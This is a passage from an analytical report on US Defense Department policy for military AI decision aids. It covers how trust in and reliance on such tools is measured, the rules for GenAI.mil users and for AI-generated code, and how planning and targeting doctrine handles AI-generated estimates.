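Operators, commanders, allies and the public each need different evidence. An operator needs to know which outputs to check, and a commander how often the staff catches bad ones. An ally might want to know whether to act on a target that an American tool found. Members of the public will never use the tool and can see few of the test results, so their confidence can depend only on whether they believe the department tests its systems honestly. One test report could give an operator justified confidence but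 give the other three groups little evidence they can use.

DoD also had a practical reason for seeking trust. According to GAO's summary of the Pathway, Responsible AI speeds up adoption by building trust, which overcomes uncertainty and hesitancy. This is sensible if people hesitate over a good tool. But a planner is right to hesitate over a week-old repair estimate, and a program designed to remove hesitation could remove this justified hesitation too.

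### Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and justified confidence

The American texts use "trust" and "confidence" for four different things:

| Notion | What it describes | How to find out | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The system | Compare its outputs with known answers | How often the tool's repair estimates are right |
| Trust | The user's attitude | Ask the user | The planner expects the tool's estimates to be sound |
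| Reliance | The user's behaviour | Watch the user or read the log | The planner puts "36 hours" into the plan without opening the report |
| Justified confidence | The link between the user's belief and the evidence | Ask for the evidence and check that it fits the present use | The planner can cite tests of repair estimates made from old reports |

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of the difference between trust and reliance. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour influenced by trust, workload, the time available and the user's confidence in their own skill. An officer with a long queue of targets may rely on a tool without trusting it because checking would take too long, while another may trust the tool but have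 no time to switch it on.

Lee and See describe two errors in relying on automation. Misuse is relying on it beyond its abilities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did this when its navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. An instruction to "ensure warfighter trust" addresses only disuse. The word "appropriate" in the CDAO fact sheet at least allows for both errors.

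Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, and the two researchers divide this match into parts that a trainer could work on separately. *Calibration* is the overall match. Users overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its abilities and distrust it when their trust falls short. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when ability changes. If one tool is right 60 percent of the time and another 95 percent, an officer who expects 75 percent from the first and 80 percent from the second has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether the user trusts the right part of the system at the right time. With high functional specificity, the planner trusts the tool's road distances more than its repair estimates if the distances are more accurate. With high temporal specificity, the planner trusts an estimate less when the situation changes, such as when enemy engineers arrive at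 the river.

### An invented example with 100 outputs

Suppose a tool gives an officer 100 outputs in an exercise, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The officer accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 90 percent. The officer accepted 95 percent of the right outputs but rejected only 30 percent of the wrong ones.

Suppose the officer corrects every wrong output they reject and replaces every right output they reject with a wrong one. The officer then fixes six errors and adds four, ending with 82 right decisions, compared with 80 if they had accepted every output unread. If the officer corrected only three of the six rejected errors, the total would fall to 79, and checking would have made the results worse.

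The acceptance rate reveals none of this. The table compares the officer with three others under the same assumptions.

| Officer | Right outputs accepted, of 80 | Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | Acceptance rate | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 |
| Rejects one output in ten at random | 72 | 18 | 90% | 74 |
| The officer in the example | 76 | 14 | 90% | 82 |
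| Catches half the errors and rejects nothing else | 80 | 10 | 90% | 90 |

Three of these officers have the same acceptance rate, but the best of them gets 16 more decisions right than the worst. If a headquarters cited a 10 percent override rate as proof of human judgment, its officers could be performing like any of these three.

A survey would not reveal the fault either. All four officers could correctly say that the tool is right about 80 percent of the time, so their overall trust would be perfectly calibrated. The officer in the example knows how often the tool errs but not where. General attitudes can even suggest the opposite of how people behave. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent.

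Knowing which kinds of output are reliable would help more. Suppose that 80 of the 100 outputs are road distances, of which 76 are right, and 20 are repair estimates, of which four are right. An officer who knew this could accept every distance and reject every repair estimate, and would end with 92 right decisions even if the replacements for the four good repair estimates were all wrong. An instructor could teach a rule about repair estimates without having to change how much the officer trusts the tool in general.

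The correct-rejection rate is harder to measure than the acceptance rate because someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and in war nobody may find out. An exercise also needs many errors to measure the rate precisely. With only 20, the officer's true rate of catching them could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 52 percent. A tool that was right 95 percent of the time would make about 20 errors in 400 outputs, so trainers would probably have to insert false outputs.

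Users tend to catch fewer errors when automation is consistently accurate. A more accurate tool may still be worth having. An officer who caught none of the errors in 100 outputs from a tool that is 95 percent accurate would pass on five, compared with 14 for the officer in the example. But the officer with the more accurate tool would be less prepared for an error that mattered.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

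Two recent experiments tested whether military people rely too much on algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 students invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the survey, in a median of 12 minutes. Each cadet identified a target in an imagined military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Dropping a right answer for the algorithm's wrong advice would show automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer when the algorithm was right would show algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine too readily.

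The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers doing a short exercise for a little course credit, so the result is weak evidence of how tired officers in a headquarters would behave.

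*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a larger and more experienced sample. Its researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the tool's recommendations reduced the aversion.

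Some of that caution may have been sound. If a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, an officer should accept a recommendation only when it is more than about 91 percent likely to be right (10 divided by 11). Rejecting an unchecked recommendation from a tool that is right 80 percent of the time would then be calibrated reliance. An explanation that persuades the officer to accept more of the tool's recommendations is an improvement only if it helps the officer distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

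Too much caution about a system's output can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

An Australian Army Research Centre study recorded the choices people made in realistic simulations, whereas earlier research on moral decisions had relied on surveys. Its findings suggest that people who work with a decision aid may sometimes not consider the aid's data at all. A log could then show an officer "accepting" a recommendation that the officer had never considered.

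None of these experiments supports the fear that soldiers will accept whatever a machine proposes. They also make it harder to defend a general order to trust AI more or less, because the right correction depends on the tool, the task and the people using it.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment" in the January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 has different priorities from the earlier texts. Under the strategy, the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026). The department issued two other memos on AI, data and innovation the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

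The memo does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want, and on that reading Hegseth was accepting that some tools will behave in unwanted ways. The word could also refer to agreement among the department's offices, since Hegseth complains at length in the same memo about bureaucratic delay.

The department's main reason is that it sees military AI as a race in which the side that learns fastest wins. Commercial models improve so quickly that soldiers using a months-old model may be at a disadvantage. The memo therefore makes delivery of the latest models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for buying them. It also relies on field experiments, in which operators report problems within days and developers correct them faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, using a system produces evidence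 that a long test before fielding would miss. The 2022 CDAO fact sheet partly supports this argument by acknowledging that nobody can test a complex system under all operating conditions.

The invented example shows how the department could be right. If a new model were right 90 times in 100, an officer who accepted every output would make more right decisions than the officer who checked the old tool and ended with 82. Withholding the new model for a year of tests would mean eight fewer right decisions in every 100. But without testing, nobody knows whether the model would be right 90 times in 100 or 70, or whether its errors would involve road distances or houses full of people.

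Replacing models rapidly also makes justified confidence harder to maintain. An officer who reviews ten outputs a day from a tool that errs once in 20 will see about 15 errors in a month, and will recognise only some of them. By the time the officer has learned where the tool goes wrong, a new model with different weaknesses may have replaced it. The old test results would then no longer justify confidence, even though the interface might look the same.

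The strategy doesn't repeal the ethical principles, the tenets or the Pathway, and it doesn't mention them by name. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as DoD's way of implementing the principles and cited the Pathway on who is responsible for what. Directive 3000.09 also reprints the principles. They remain in force on paper, though that doesn't show how far the department carried out the Pathway.

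Their practical standing is weaker. The strategy requires the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. A passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" covers ideological bias in models and vendors' limits on lawful military use, but not users' judgment or trust. The memo also lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Because the principles and the Pathway rest on memos rather than a statute, the board could apparently waive a test that only they require.

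In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that tools which recommend targets or rank courses of action can introduce errors, bias and risks of escalation. Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out such tools, and the Responsible AI texts are among the few that cover them, so weakening those texts matters more for planners than for weapon crews. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by DoD's own National Defense University, Annett and Giordano criticize the push for rapid adoption as a change in who holds authority over decisions.

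An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, raises a problem that good calibration would not solve. Decision aids influence how people respond to each recommendation, but they also let a force find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. Even officers who caught every wrong recommendation could approve far more strikes than before, causing more destruction in total.

The strategy's choice of metrics may affect users most directly. It calls adoption rates "decisive variables" and orders the CDAO to measure AI systems' usage and "mission impact." These measurements will largely determine which systems keep their funding. On usage alone, an officer who accepts every output scores at least as well as one who catches half the errors. The measure of mission impact could correct for this if the CDAO counted how many wrong outputs users catch, which the memo allows.

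## Rules for service members who use generative AI

On 9 December 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced GenAI.mil in a memo to all DoD personnel (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*) and told them to start using it at once. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day", he wrote, in a passage that Joint Base San Antonio reproduced on its website. The tool also includes a reminder to double-check everything it produces. The services' rules on judging AI output add little to that reminder, but their rules on what users may type in are much more specific.

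### From the first memos to GenAI.mil

The first memos dealt mostly with public chatbots. In September 2023, the Navy's acting chief information officer warned that language models save every prompt and required people to verify and validate the output, according to Federal News Network. On 29 September, the Space Force paused all use of government data on web-based generative tools, according to TechYes' *The US Space Force is the latest organization to stop employees from* (2023). The CDAO preferred risk assessments to outright bans. In early guidance reported by DefenseScoop, it asked organisations to document the risks of each use and justify those they accepted, and it prohibited entering classified or controlled unclassified information (CUI, sensitive but not secret) in public tools.

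The services then built their own tools. The Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, opened in June 2024 and had 700,000 users before it closed in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to* reported that all five services within DoD had adopted GenAI.mil by early February 2026, though the Army also kept its older models available.

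The services have replaced their generative AI tools more thoroughly than their rules for using them. The Army's main text is still the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), which remains in effect until superseded and apparently has not been replaced. The Marine Corps issued similar guidance in December 2024 that listed the Navy's 2023 memo as superseded (Marine Corps, 2024). Yet the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), the January message that adopted GenAI.mil, still cites the Navy memo as a reference.

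The Navy ordered its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April 2026. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports what the order prohibits users from entering but does not mention a duty to check outputs.

The position of the Air Force and Space Force is the least clear. The Air Force issued a doctrine note on AI's benefits and limits in 2025, according to Smith (2025), in *Air Force Publishes Resource to Equip Airmen With Fundamental AI Understanding*. The Department of the Air Force, which runs both services, cleared an AI strategy for publication in April 2026. But neither service appears to have published its own rules for people who use GenAI.mil, so airmen and Guardians (members of the Space Force) may have only the platform's limits and its reminder.

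The table shows what the other services' texts require of users.

| | Army | Navy | Marine Corps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | Users should "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" | Human verification, under the 2023 memo | The Army's wording, plus a duty to evaluate outputs critically before official use |
| Disclosure | Users should label any document made wholly or partly with AI, and use their "best judgment" on adding a citation | None reported | Users are responsible for the same labels |
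| Responsibility | Users answer for products and decisions made with AI's help | None reported | Users are accountable for any product derived from GenAI.mil |
| Forbidden entries | Anything the tool is not accredited to handle | Personal and health information | Personal, health and classified information |
| Required training | Yearly security and records courses | None reported | One 45-minute AI course |

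The Army's rule holds users responsible for accepting what the tool produces, but not inherently responsible for the output itself. However, the rule applies to "System Users", a term that does not clearly include a commander who reads a plan someone else made with the tool.

### Data, product and judgment

The instructions fall into three groups, covering the data a user enters, the resulting document, and the user's judgment of the output. The five questions in the first section show how far each group can be tested.

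| Question | Data | Product | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Every user | Every user | Every user |
| What act? | Keeps forbidden information out of the tool | Labels the document | "Distrusts and verifies" |
| Which conditions? | Any entry | Any document made wholly or partly with AI | Before using an output |
| What level? | None may go in | Every such document | All outputs, but no measure of how thoroughly |
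| What check? | Inspection of entries, which users cannot expect to be private | A reader can look for the label | None stated |

The most concrete rules are about data. Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, part of an online guide for Marines that isn't itself an order, warns that entering personal, health or classified information may lead to disciplinary action. But the guide also suggests using GenAI.mil to draft award citations, which name individuals, and a name combined with enough career details might count as personal information. A sergeant can avoid this problem by leaving the name out until the draft is finished.

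The rules for products made with AI are nearly as concrete, but the Marine texts conflict. The 2024 guidance makes users responsible for labelling any document made with AI. According to Semper Admin's *Practical AI Use for Marines*, a message on AI in the Corps' communications work does not require formal annotation of written products. A Marine who reads only the Semper Admin guide would probably leave the label off. A reader may also be unable to tell whether an unlabelled document needed a label.

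"Distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" is firmer than "appropriate levels of human judgment" because it requires users to check every output before they use it. But it does not define "verify." For a summary of a 100-page report, verifying could mean rereading the report, checking three figures, or asking the model whether it is sure.

Thorough checking also takes up some of the time that the tool saves. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Rogelberg. If checking each statement against its source took a hypothetical 50 hours, the saving would fall from 195 hours to 145. That is still a large saving, but a user who did the checking would take 11 times as long as a colleague who skipped it.

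The practical guide for Marines comes closer to describing a task that can be trained. It instructs them to verify every fact, citation and number against authoritative sources, and lists errors to look for, such as orders that don't exist. An instructor could put a false order number and a wrong total into a draft and count how many students found both. The guide also recommends conventional methods for urgent, high-stakes tasks when nobody has the capacity to verify the output. Because the guide is not an order, a Marine who ignores this advice has not necessarily broken a rule.

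### What the training contains

The Marine course is the clearest case of required AI training. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to complete it once, by 31 December 2026. The course takes about 45 minutes online and covers key concepts, practical applications and how AI can support decisions. A spokesman for the training command told Marine Corps Times (*Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end*, 2026) that it also covers responsible use, through interview-style segments with experts. Task & Purpose (2026) could not obtain details of the questions or answers in those segments.

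The course has a practical part, which students can do on GenAI.mil or with a commercial chatbot on a personal device, but the order mentions no examination or pass mark. The Corps notes completion in each Marine's training record, and Semper Admin's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)* describes this tracking as "for compliance, not credit". A commander can therefore find out who finished the course but not who can spot a bad output.

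The course aims to give graduates "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation" with AI so that they work faster. That aim would be hard to test in any case. Counting how often Marines use AI after the course would not measure their judgment. Intermediate and advanced courses are due in fiscal 2027 and could include the test that this one lacks.

The Army's required training is older and mostly about data. Guidance issued by its chief information officer's staff in August 2025 requires yearly courses on operations security, information security, controlled unclassified information, cyber awareness and records management, the subjects where the Army's AI rules are already clearest (U.S. Army, 2025). On AI itself, personnel must only "develop awareness of its responsible use".

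DoD offers free GenAI.mil training to everyone. According to the platform's launch announcement on the Department of War's AI website, the sessions are designed "to build confidence in using AI". But users also need some doubt to rely on AI appropriately. One senior enlisted leader told DefenseScoop that the platform had appeared in an email that addressed nobody's concerns, and he decided not to use it for the time being. He may have missed out on a useful tool, and spending 45 minutes reviewing good and bad outputs might have given him better grounds for deciding.

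### The August 2026 rules for AI-generated code

DoD has written much firmer rules for software developers. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that its chief information officer signed on 31 August and that took effect on 8 September, classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". It applies across the department, apart from research and prototype software that has not gone into acquisition or operational use. Its main requirements are:

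- A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- All AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write.
- Before the code joins a project, the review must cover security vulnerabilities, safety, logical errors, subtle bugs, possible copying of protected work, licences and security controls.
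- Each project must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test its software.
- Appropriate members of development teams must have training that includes the common vulnerabilities in AI-generated code.

An inspector could ask to see the approval for a particular change and the name of the model that wrote it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) also highlights the clause that keeps developers fully accountable for code they generate with AI. The service texts make users accountable in much the same way, but the instruction adds a procedure for meeting that responsibility.

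The guidance does not specify how many faults a reviewer may miss, and a tired reviewer could approve 500 lines of code after reading 50. It also does not specify which team members are "appropriate" for training or whether developers may approve their own AI-generated changes.

### Code review and the staff estimate

DoD could write firm rules for code partly because developers already reviewed each other's work before language models existed. The drafters only had to require the same process for AI-generated code. In that process, a reviewer can refuse a change, and tests compare what a program does with what it should do. If a program returns 36 when it should return 12, there is little room for dispute about whether it is wrong.

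Mistakes in code are also easier to reverse than a brigade's decision to drive into enemy armour. DoD's software playbook, Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, recommends keeping versions of prompts, logging model outputs and being able to restore an earlier version of the code.

Developers at the Navy's Dahlgren weapons centre reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, their software lead told GovCIO in *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't show whether the developers rejected the right outputs, though Dahlgren could test this by planting faults in the code.

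A staff estimate has some of the same supports. In the bridge case, the intelligence section could review the estimated repair time, and the chief of staff could refuse to pass on a plan without that review. The staff could also log the prompt, the model and the source report as easily as a developer could. But they can't test the estimate against a known answer, because nobody knows how long the enemy will take to repair the bridge until the repair is finished.

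Partial tests are still possible. An army engineer could estimate the repair time without seeing the tool's figure, and the staff could investigate any large difference. A headquarters could also run the tool on old reports about bridges whose repair times it knows. If the tool gave 36 hours for ten bridges that took an average of 15, the staff would have reason to distrust its next estimate. The software instruction may already require similar testing, because each service or agency must set measurable performance benchmarks for an "AI-enabled capability" and verify them before deployment. If the brigade's tool counts as one, the organisation, not the planner, should already have tested it.

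The format of an answer can determine which rules apply. If the planner asks a model to write a script that calculates repair times, the instruction, on a plain reading, requires a review of that script for logical errors. If the model gives the same figure in a sentence, only the service's rule to distrust and verify it applies. Since July 2025, DoD has had a separate instruction for AI in public affairs, *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but it appears to have no equivalent for the estimates behind an attack.

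### The week-old report under the current rules

Suppose the brigade is American and its planner follows every Army rule, along with the Marine rules and the practical guide. The data rules apply first and might prevent the planner from using the AI at all. An attack plan and an intelligence report on enemy engineers would probably be classified, so the planner could not enter them on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. That would keep the bad estimate out of this plan, but the purpose of the restriction is to protect secrets. Once DoD offers the same models on its secret networks, the planner could enter both documents there.

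On a network that allowed the material, the planner would label the plan as partly AI-generated and verify the repair estimate. The planner could open the intelligence report, find "36 hours" in it, and conclude that the tool had quoted it correctly. This check would catch an invented number. It would also satisfy the instruction to verify every number against an authoritative source, if an intelligence report counts as authoritative.

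The planner might notice the date while the report was open, but no rule requires the planner to check it or explains what to do if the report is a week old. The practical guide tells Marines to "verify recency", but this advice is for a model whose training data ends before the latest policies. The guide's remedy is a web search, which would not show whether enemy engineers had reached the river.

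The broader duty to evaluate outputs critically could cover the age of the report. A careful planner would read it that way and ask the intelligence section for an update, but one who stopped after matching the number could still claim to have complied, and an inspector would have no written standard for disputing the claim. If the bridge reopened early, the planner would still be responsible for the plan, but would learn that the check had been too shallow only after the attack had begun.

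Treating the estimate as unverified input would help if an intelligence officer had to approve it before the staff could use it. The Army could not simply copy software reviewers' checklist, though. The officer's checklist would need to include the date of the source, because even a flawless script would return 36 hours if someone gave it the week-old report.

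## AI-generated estimates and plans in planning and targeting doctrine

Planning doctrine already contains part of the checklist that the rules for generative AI lack. U.S. Army staffs plan with the military decision-making process, a seven-step sequence that begins when a headquarters receives a mission and ends when it issues orders. The Army's main manual for the process is *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022). A tool like the brigade's could do much of the work in the five middle steps, each of which already had a human check before the tool existed.

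| Step | What the staff does | What a language model can supply | Existing human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Works out the task, its limits, the facts and the assumptions | Summaries of orders and reports, lists of tasks, first estimates | Staff list assumptions separately from facts; the commander gives guidance |
| Developing courses of action | Drafts different ways to do the task | Several complete plans within minutes | Five screening criteria |
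| Analysing them | Wargames each plan against the enemy | The enemy's moves and the result of each turn | An intelligence officer plays the enemy |
| Comparing them | Scores the plans against each other | Scores and a ranking | Staff choose the criteria before the wargame |
| Decision | Briefs the commander | A briefing and draft orders | The commander approves, changes or rejects the plan |

### How the old checks treat the repair estimate

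The first check, on assumptions, is the most useful. An assumption must be both likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue, and the staff should look for information that would confirm it as fact. The 36-hour repair time in the bridge case is an assumption. If the planner lists it as one, the intelligence section must try to confirm it before the attack, and a week-old report is an obvious reason to send a drone. This procedure is more specific than the Army's instruction to "distrust and verify".

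But the brigade's staff asked the tool for finished plans, so it did some of the mission analysis, and the staff never listed the tool's assumption about the bridge. To use the old check, someone would have to go through the finished plan and list every assumption in it.

The staff then screens each plan, which must be feasible with the time and forces available, acceptable in its risks, suitable for the mission, distinguishable from the other plans, and complete. The recommended plan could meet all five criteria, because the staff would judge its feasibility using the same 36-hour figure. Distinguishability deserves more attention than it used to, since a language model asked for three plans may return three that differ only in their routes. If all three depend on the bridge staying closed, the commander has fewer real alternatives than the three in the briefing.

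In the comparison, staffs often use a matrix that multiplies a plan's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds the results. Suppose the scores run from 1 to 3 (best), and the weights are 3 for speed, 2 for low losses and 1 for simplicity. The bridge plan scores 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 17. A slower plan scores 2, 2 and 3, for a total of 13. If the enemy can repair the bridge in 12 hours, the bridge plan's scores might fall to 2, 1 and 2, and its total to 10. The slower plan, still at 13, would then rank first.

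The method itself can also be wrong. In April 2016 the U.S. Army corrected errors in the instructions for weighting criteria in its 2014 manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*. FM 5-0 has since replaced several of that manual's chapters. A model that learned from an uncorrected copy could repeat those errors in a neatly formatted table.

Doctrine also calls for a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinate units. With 24 hours until an attack, the brigade's staff would have eight hours. If a tool drafts the plans in a minute, the staff can spend most of those hours testing assumptions or send out the order early. The rule permits either, and subordinate units would have good reasons to want the order early.

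### The age of the planning manuals

Most American planning manuals predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They could have covered automation in general, but hardly a staff that receives a complete plan from a chatbot.

The U.S. Air Force has newer texts. Its *Air Force Doctrine Publication 5-0, Planning* (2025) came out in January, about seven months after the service opened its own chatbot, and its doctrine note on AI, AFDN 25-1, followed later that year. Both were still listed in the *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), dated 20 April.

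| Publication | Edition | Guidance on AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Publication (JP) 5-0, *Joint Planning* | December 2020 | None for chatbots, judging by its date |
| Army ADP 5-0, *The Operations Process* | July 2019 | None for chatbots, judging by its date |
| Army FM 5-0 | 2022, apparently reissued in November 2024 | None for chatbots in the 2022 text, judging by its date; unclear for the later one |
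| Marine Corps planning publications, MCDP 5 and MCWP 5-10 | 1997 and 2016 | None for chatbots, judging by their dates |
| Air Force AFDP 5-0, *Planning* | January 2025 | Unclear |
| Air Force AFDN 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence* | 2025 | Covers AI's benefits and limits, in a document separate from the planning manual |

Some of these editions may no longer be current. The Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in 2024 and again in 2026 without putting either version online, so it could have done the same with JP 5-0. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026), which the British government posted on 19 June, is the newest edition. It is recent enough to address AI, but it is unclear whether it does.

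Training material is also unevenly up to date. The reading list in the Joint Staff's *Keystone Joint Operations Module (JOM)*, a course for senior enlisted leaders, includes papers from May 2026 on the chief of staff's role and on headquarters decision-making, but its paper on design and planning is still the first edition, from July 2013.

Doctrine changes slowly by design. The Joint Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) bases it on "extant capabilities", best practices and validated lessons, and gives a full revision a notional timeline of 300 days. DoD wants new models within 30 days of their release, so it could adopt and replace several during one revision. Drafters can hardly keep up with particular models, but a rule that every estimate must carry the date of its source would apply to all of them.

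A staff's usual way of checking a junior officer's draft only partly suits AI-generated plans, though some people may think it makes new rules unnecessary. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who writes Army doctrine with the help of AI, compared the tool to a "resourceful and motivated young officer who might not know all the information", as DefenseScoop reported in February 2026. The comparison works for the screening criteria, which apply to a plan whoever wrote it. It works less well when the staff asks questions about the plan. A lieutenant who wrote "36 hours" can explain that the number came from last week's report and that nobody has looked at the river since, but a language model's answer to the same question is another output that someone has to check.

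A lieutenant also usually writes only one estimate while other officers write theirs, so the supply officer may notice that the intelligence officer's figure looks wrong. If a single tool drafts all the estimates, the staff loses some of those chances to catch an error, and the manuals don't require other checks to replace them.

Units can write their own procedures until the formal doctrine appears. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, offers five drafts for this purpose.

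### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026. It is unclassified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition, so outsiders know about the new one from Bloomberg News, which reviewed it and reported on it in June.

The new version has a chapter on the future of targeting. It describes current systems as "human in the loop" and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which most people would call human on the loop. It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

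The new chapter is probably one of the "futures chapters" that the Joint Staff introduced in November 2025 to cover emerging practices and possible challenges. If so, it is a prediction of what forces might do and doesn't authorize any commander to do it. It also gives units nothing to practise yet, because joint commands choose their essential tasks from an approved list, and the tasks on that list must reflect existing capabilities.

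Elsewhere, the document warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". This warning fails most of the five questions from the first section because it doesn't specify who must do what, how much reliance is too much, or how anyone would check. It could also excuse the 20-second approval, because an officer who glanced at the screen could claim to have provided the oversight. An appendix adds that automation is no replacement for "human thinking or proactive communications", which is sound advice, but an examiner could not grade whether someone had followed it.

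The drafters are more demanding about ethics, writing that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and "requires the establishment of unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine doesn't include any. DoD has had ethical principles for AI since 2020, so the drafters apparently thought those were too ambiguous or didn't cover the problem. The pending update to Directive 3000.09 might help, if it covers software that recommends targets.

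Commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. Like Senator Kelly's amendment on "ultimate human responsibility", this establishes who is responsible for a strike but not which recommendations need further review. Lyngaas (2026) reports for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law also makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

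The passage on corroboration comes closest to a procedure. According to the drafters, AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to confirm information about a target. That works if the data are independent and recent. Three satellite pictures of the same building from last year can match without showing who uses it today.

A February strike on a school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran, allegedly relied on outdated data. Bloomberg News reports that an estimated 120 children died, while Iranian state media report at least 168 deaths. Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI contributed to the error. The new doctrine adds material on reducing civilian harm, but it is unclear whether the Iran war influenced it.

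Targeting experts told Bloomberg News that more automation could help prevent errors, for example by comparing each target with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. A headquarters could require the software to run this comparison before every approval and an officer to resolve each mismatch in writing. An inspector could then look for approvals without the comparison. Public maps also go out of date, so a match would be weaker evidence than a mismatch.

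### "Always in the loop"

When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that DoD "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth had told senators in the spring that "We follow the law and humans make decisions", according to Lyngaas.

These statements describe the present and the chapter describes a possible future, so they don't contradict each other. But "always" could no longer be true if the military adopted completely autonomous systems. The word "critical" is also open to interpretation. When software ranks several hundred vehicles and an officer has time to consider only the first 20, the ranking determines which vehicles a person considers, but the Pentagon might not count it as a critical decision.

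On the day of the reply, DoD also announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley of the CDAO said the network would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, doubts that such promises can hold and argues that human oversight must be redesigned because its present form cannot work when targeting happens at machine speed. Crifasi, a retired targeting officer of the 82nd Airborne Division, is more optimistic in *Targeting at Machine Speed*. He would build AI into the Army's targeting process (decide, detect, deliver, assess) and keep humans at the key decision points. The two positions overlap, because any new design would include a list of the points at which a person must decide and the time each decision needs. Inspectors could also use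 this list to test the claim that a human is always in the loop.

The services may not have adopted the AI chapter yet. The Air Force issued new targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the doctrine incorporates changes from the joint publication, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on civilian harm. Its summary of the targeting doctrine doesn't mention AI, although the newsletter lists AI among the changes to a publication on weapons of mass destruction. The targeting doctrine may therefore contain little new on AI.

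### Experiments with AI in planning

The Army's best-known planning experiment is COA-GPT, a language-model system that drafts courses of action. Its developers, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, published a first test in 2024. They gave the system a mission described in text and a map, had it plan for a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, and let a person correct its drafts. They reported that COA-GPT produced sound plans within seconds, faster than reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

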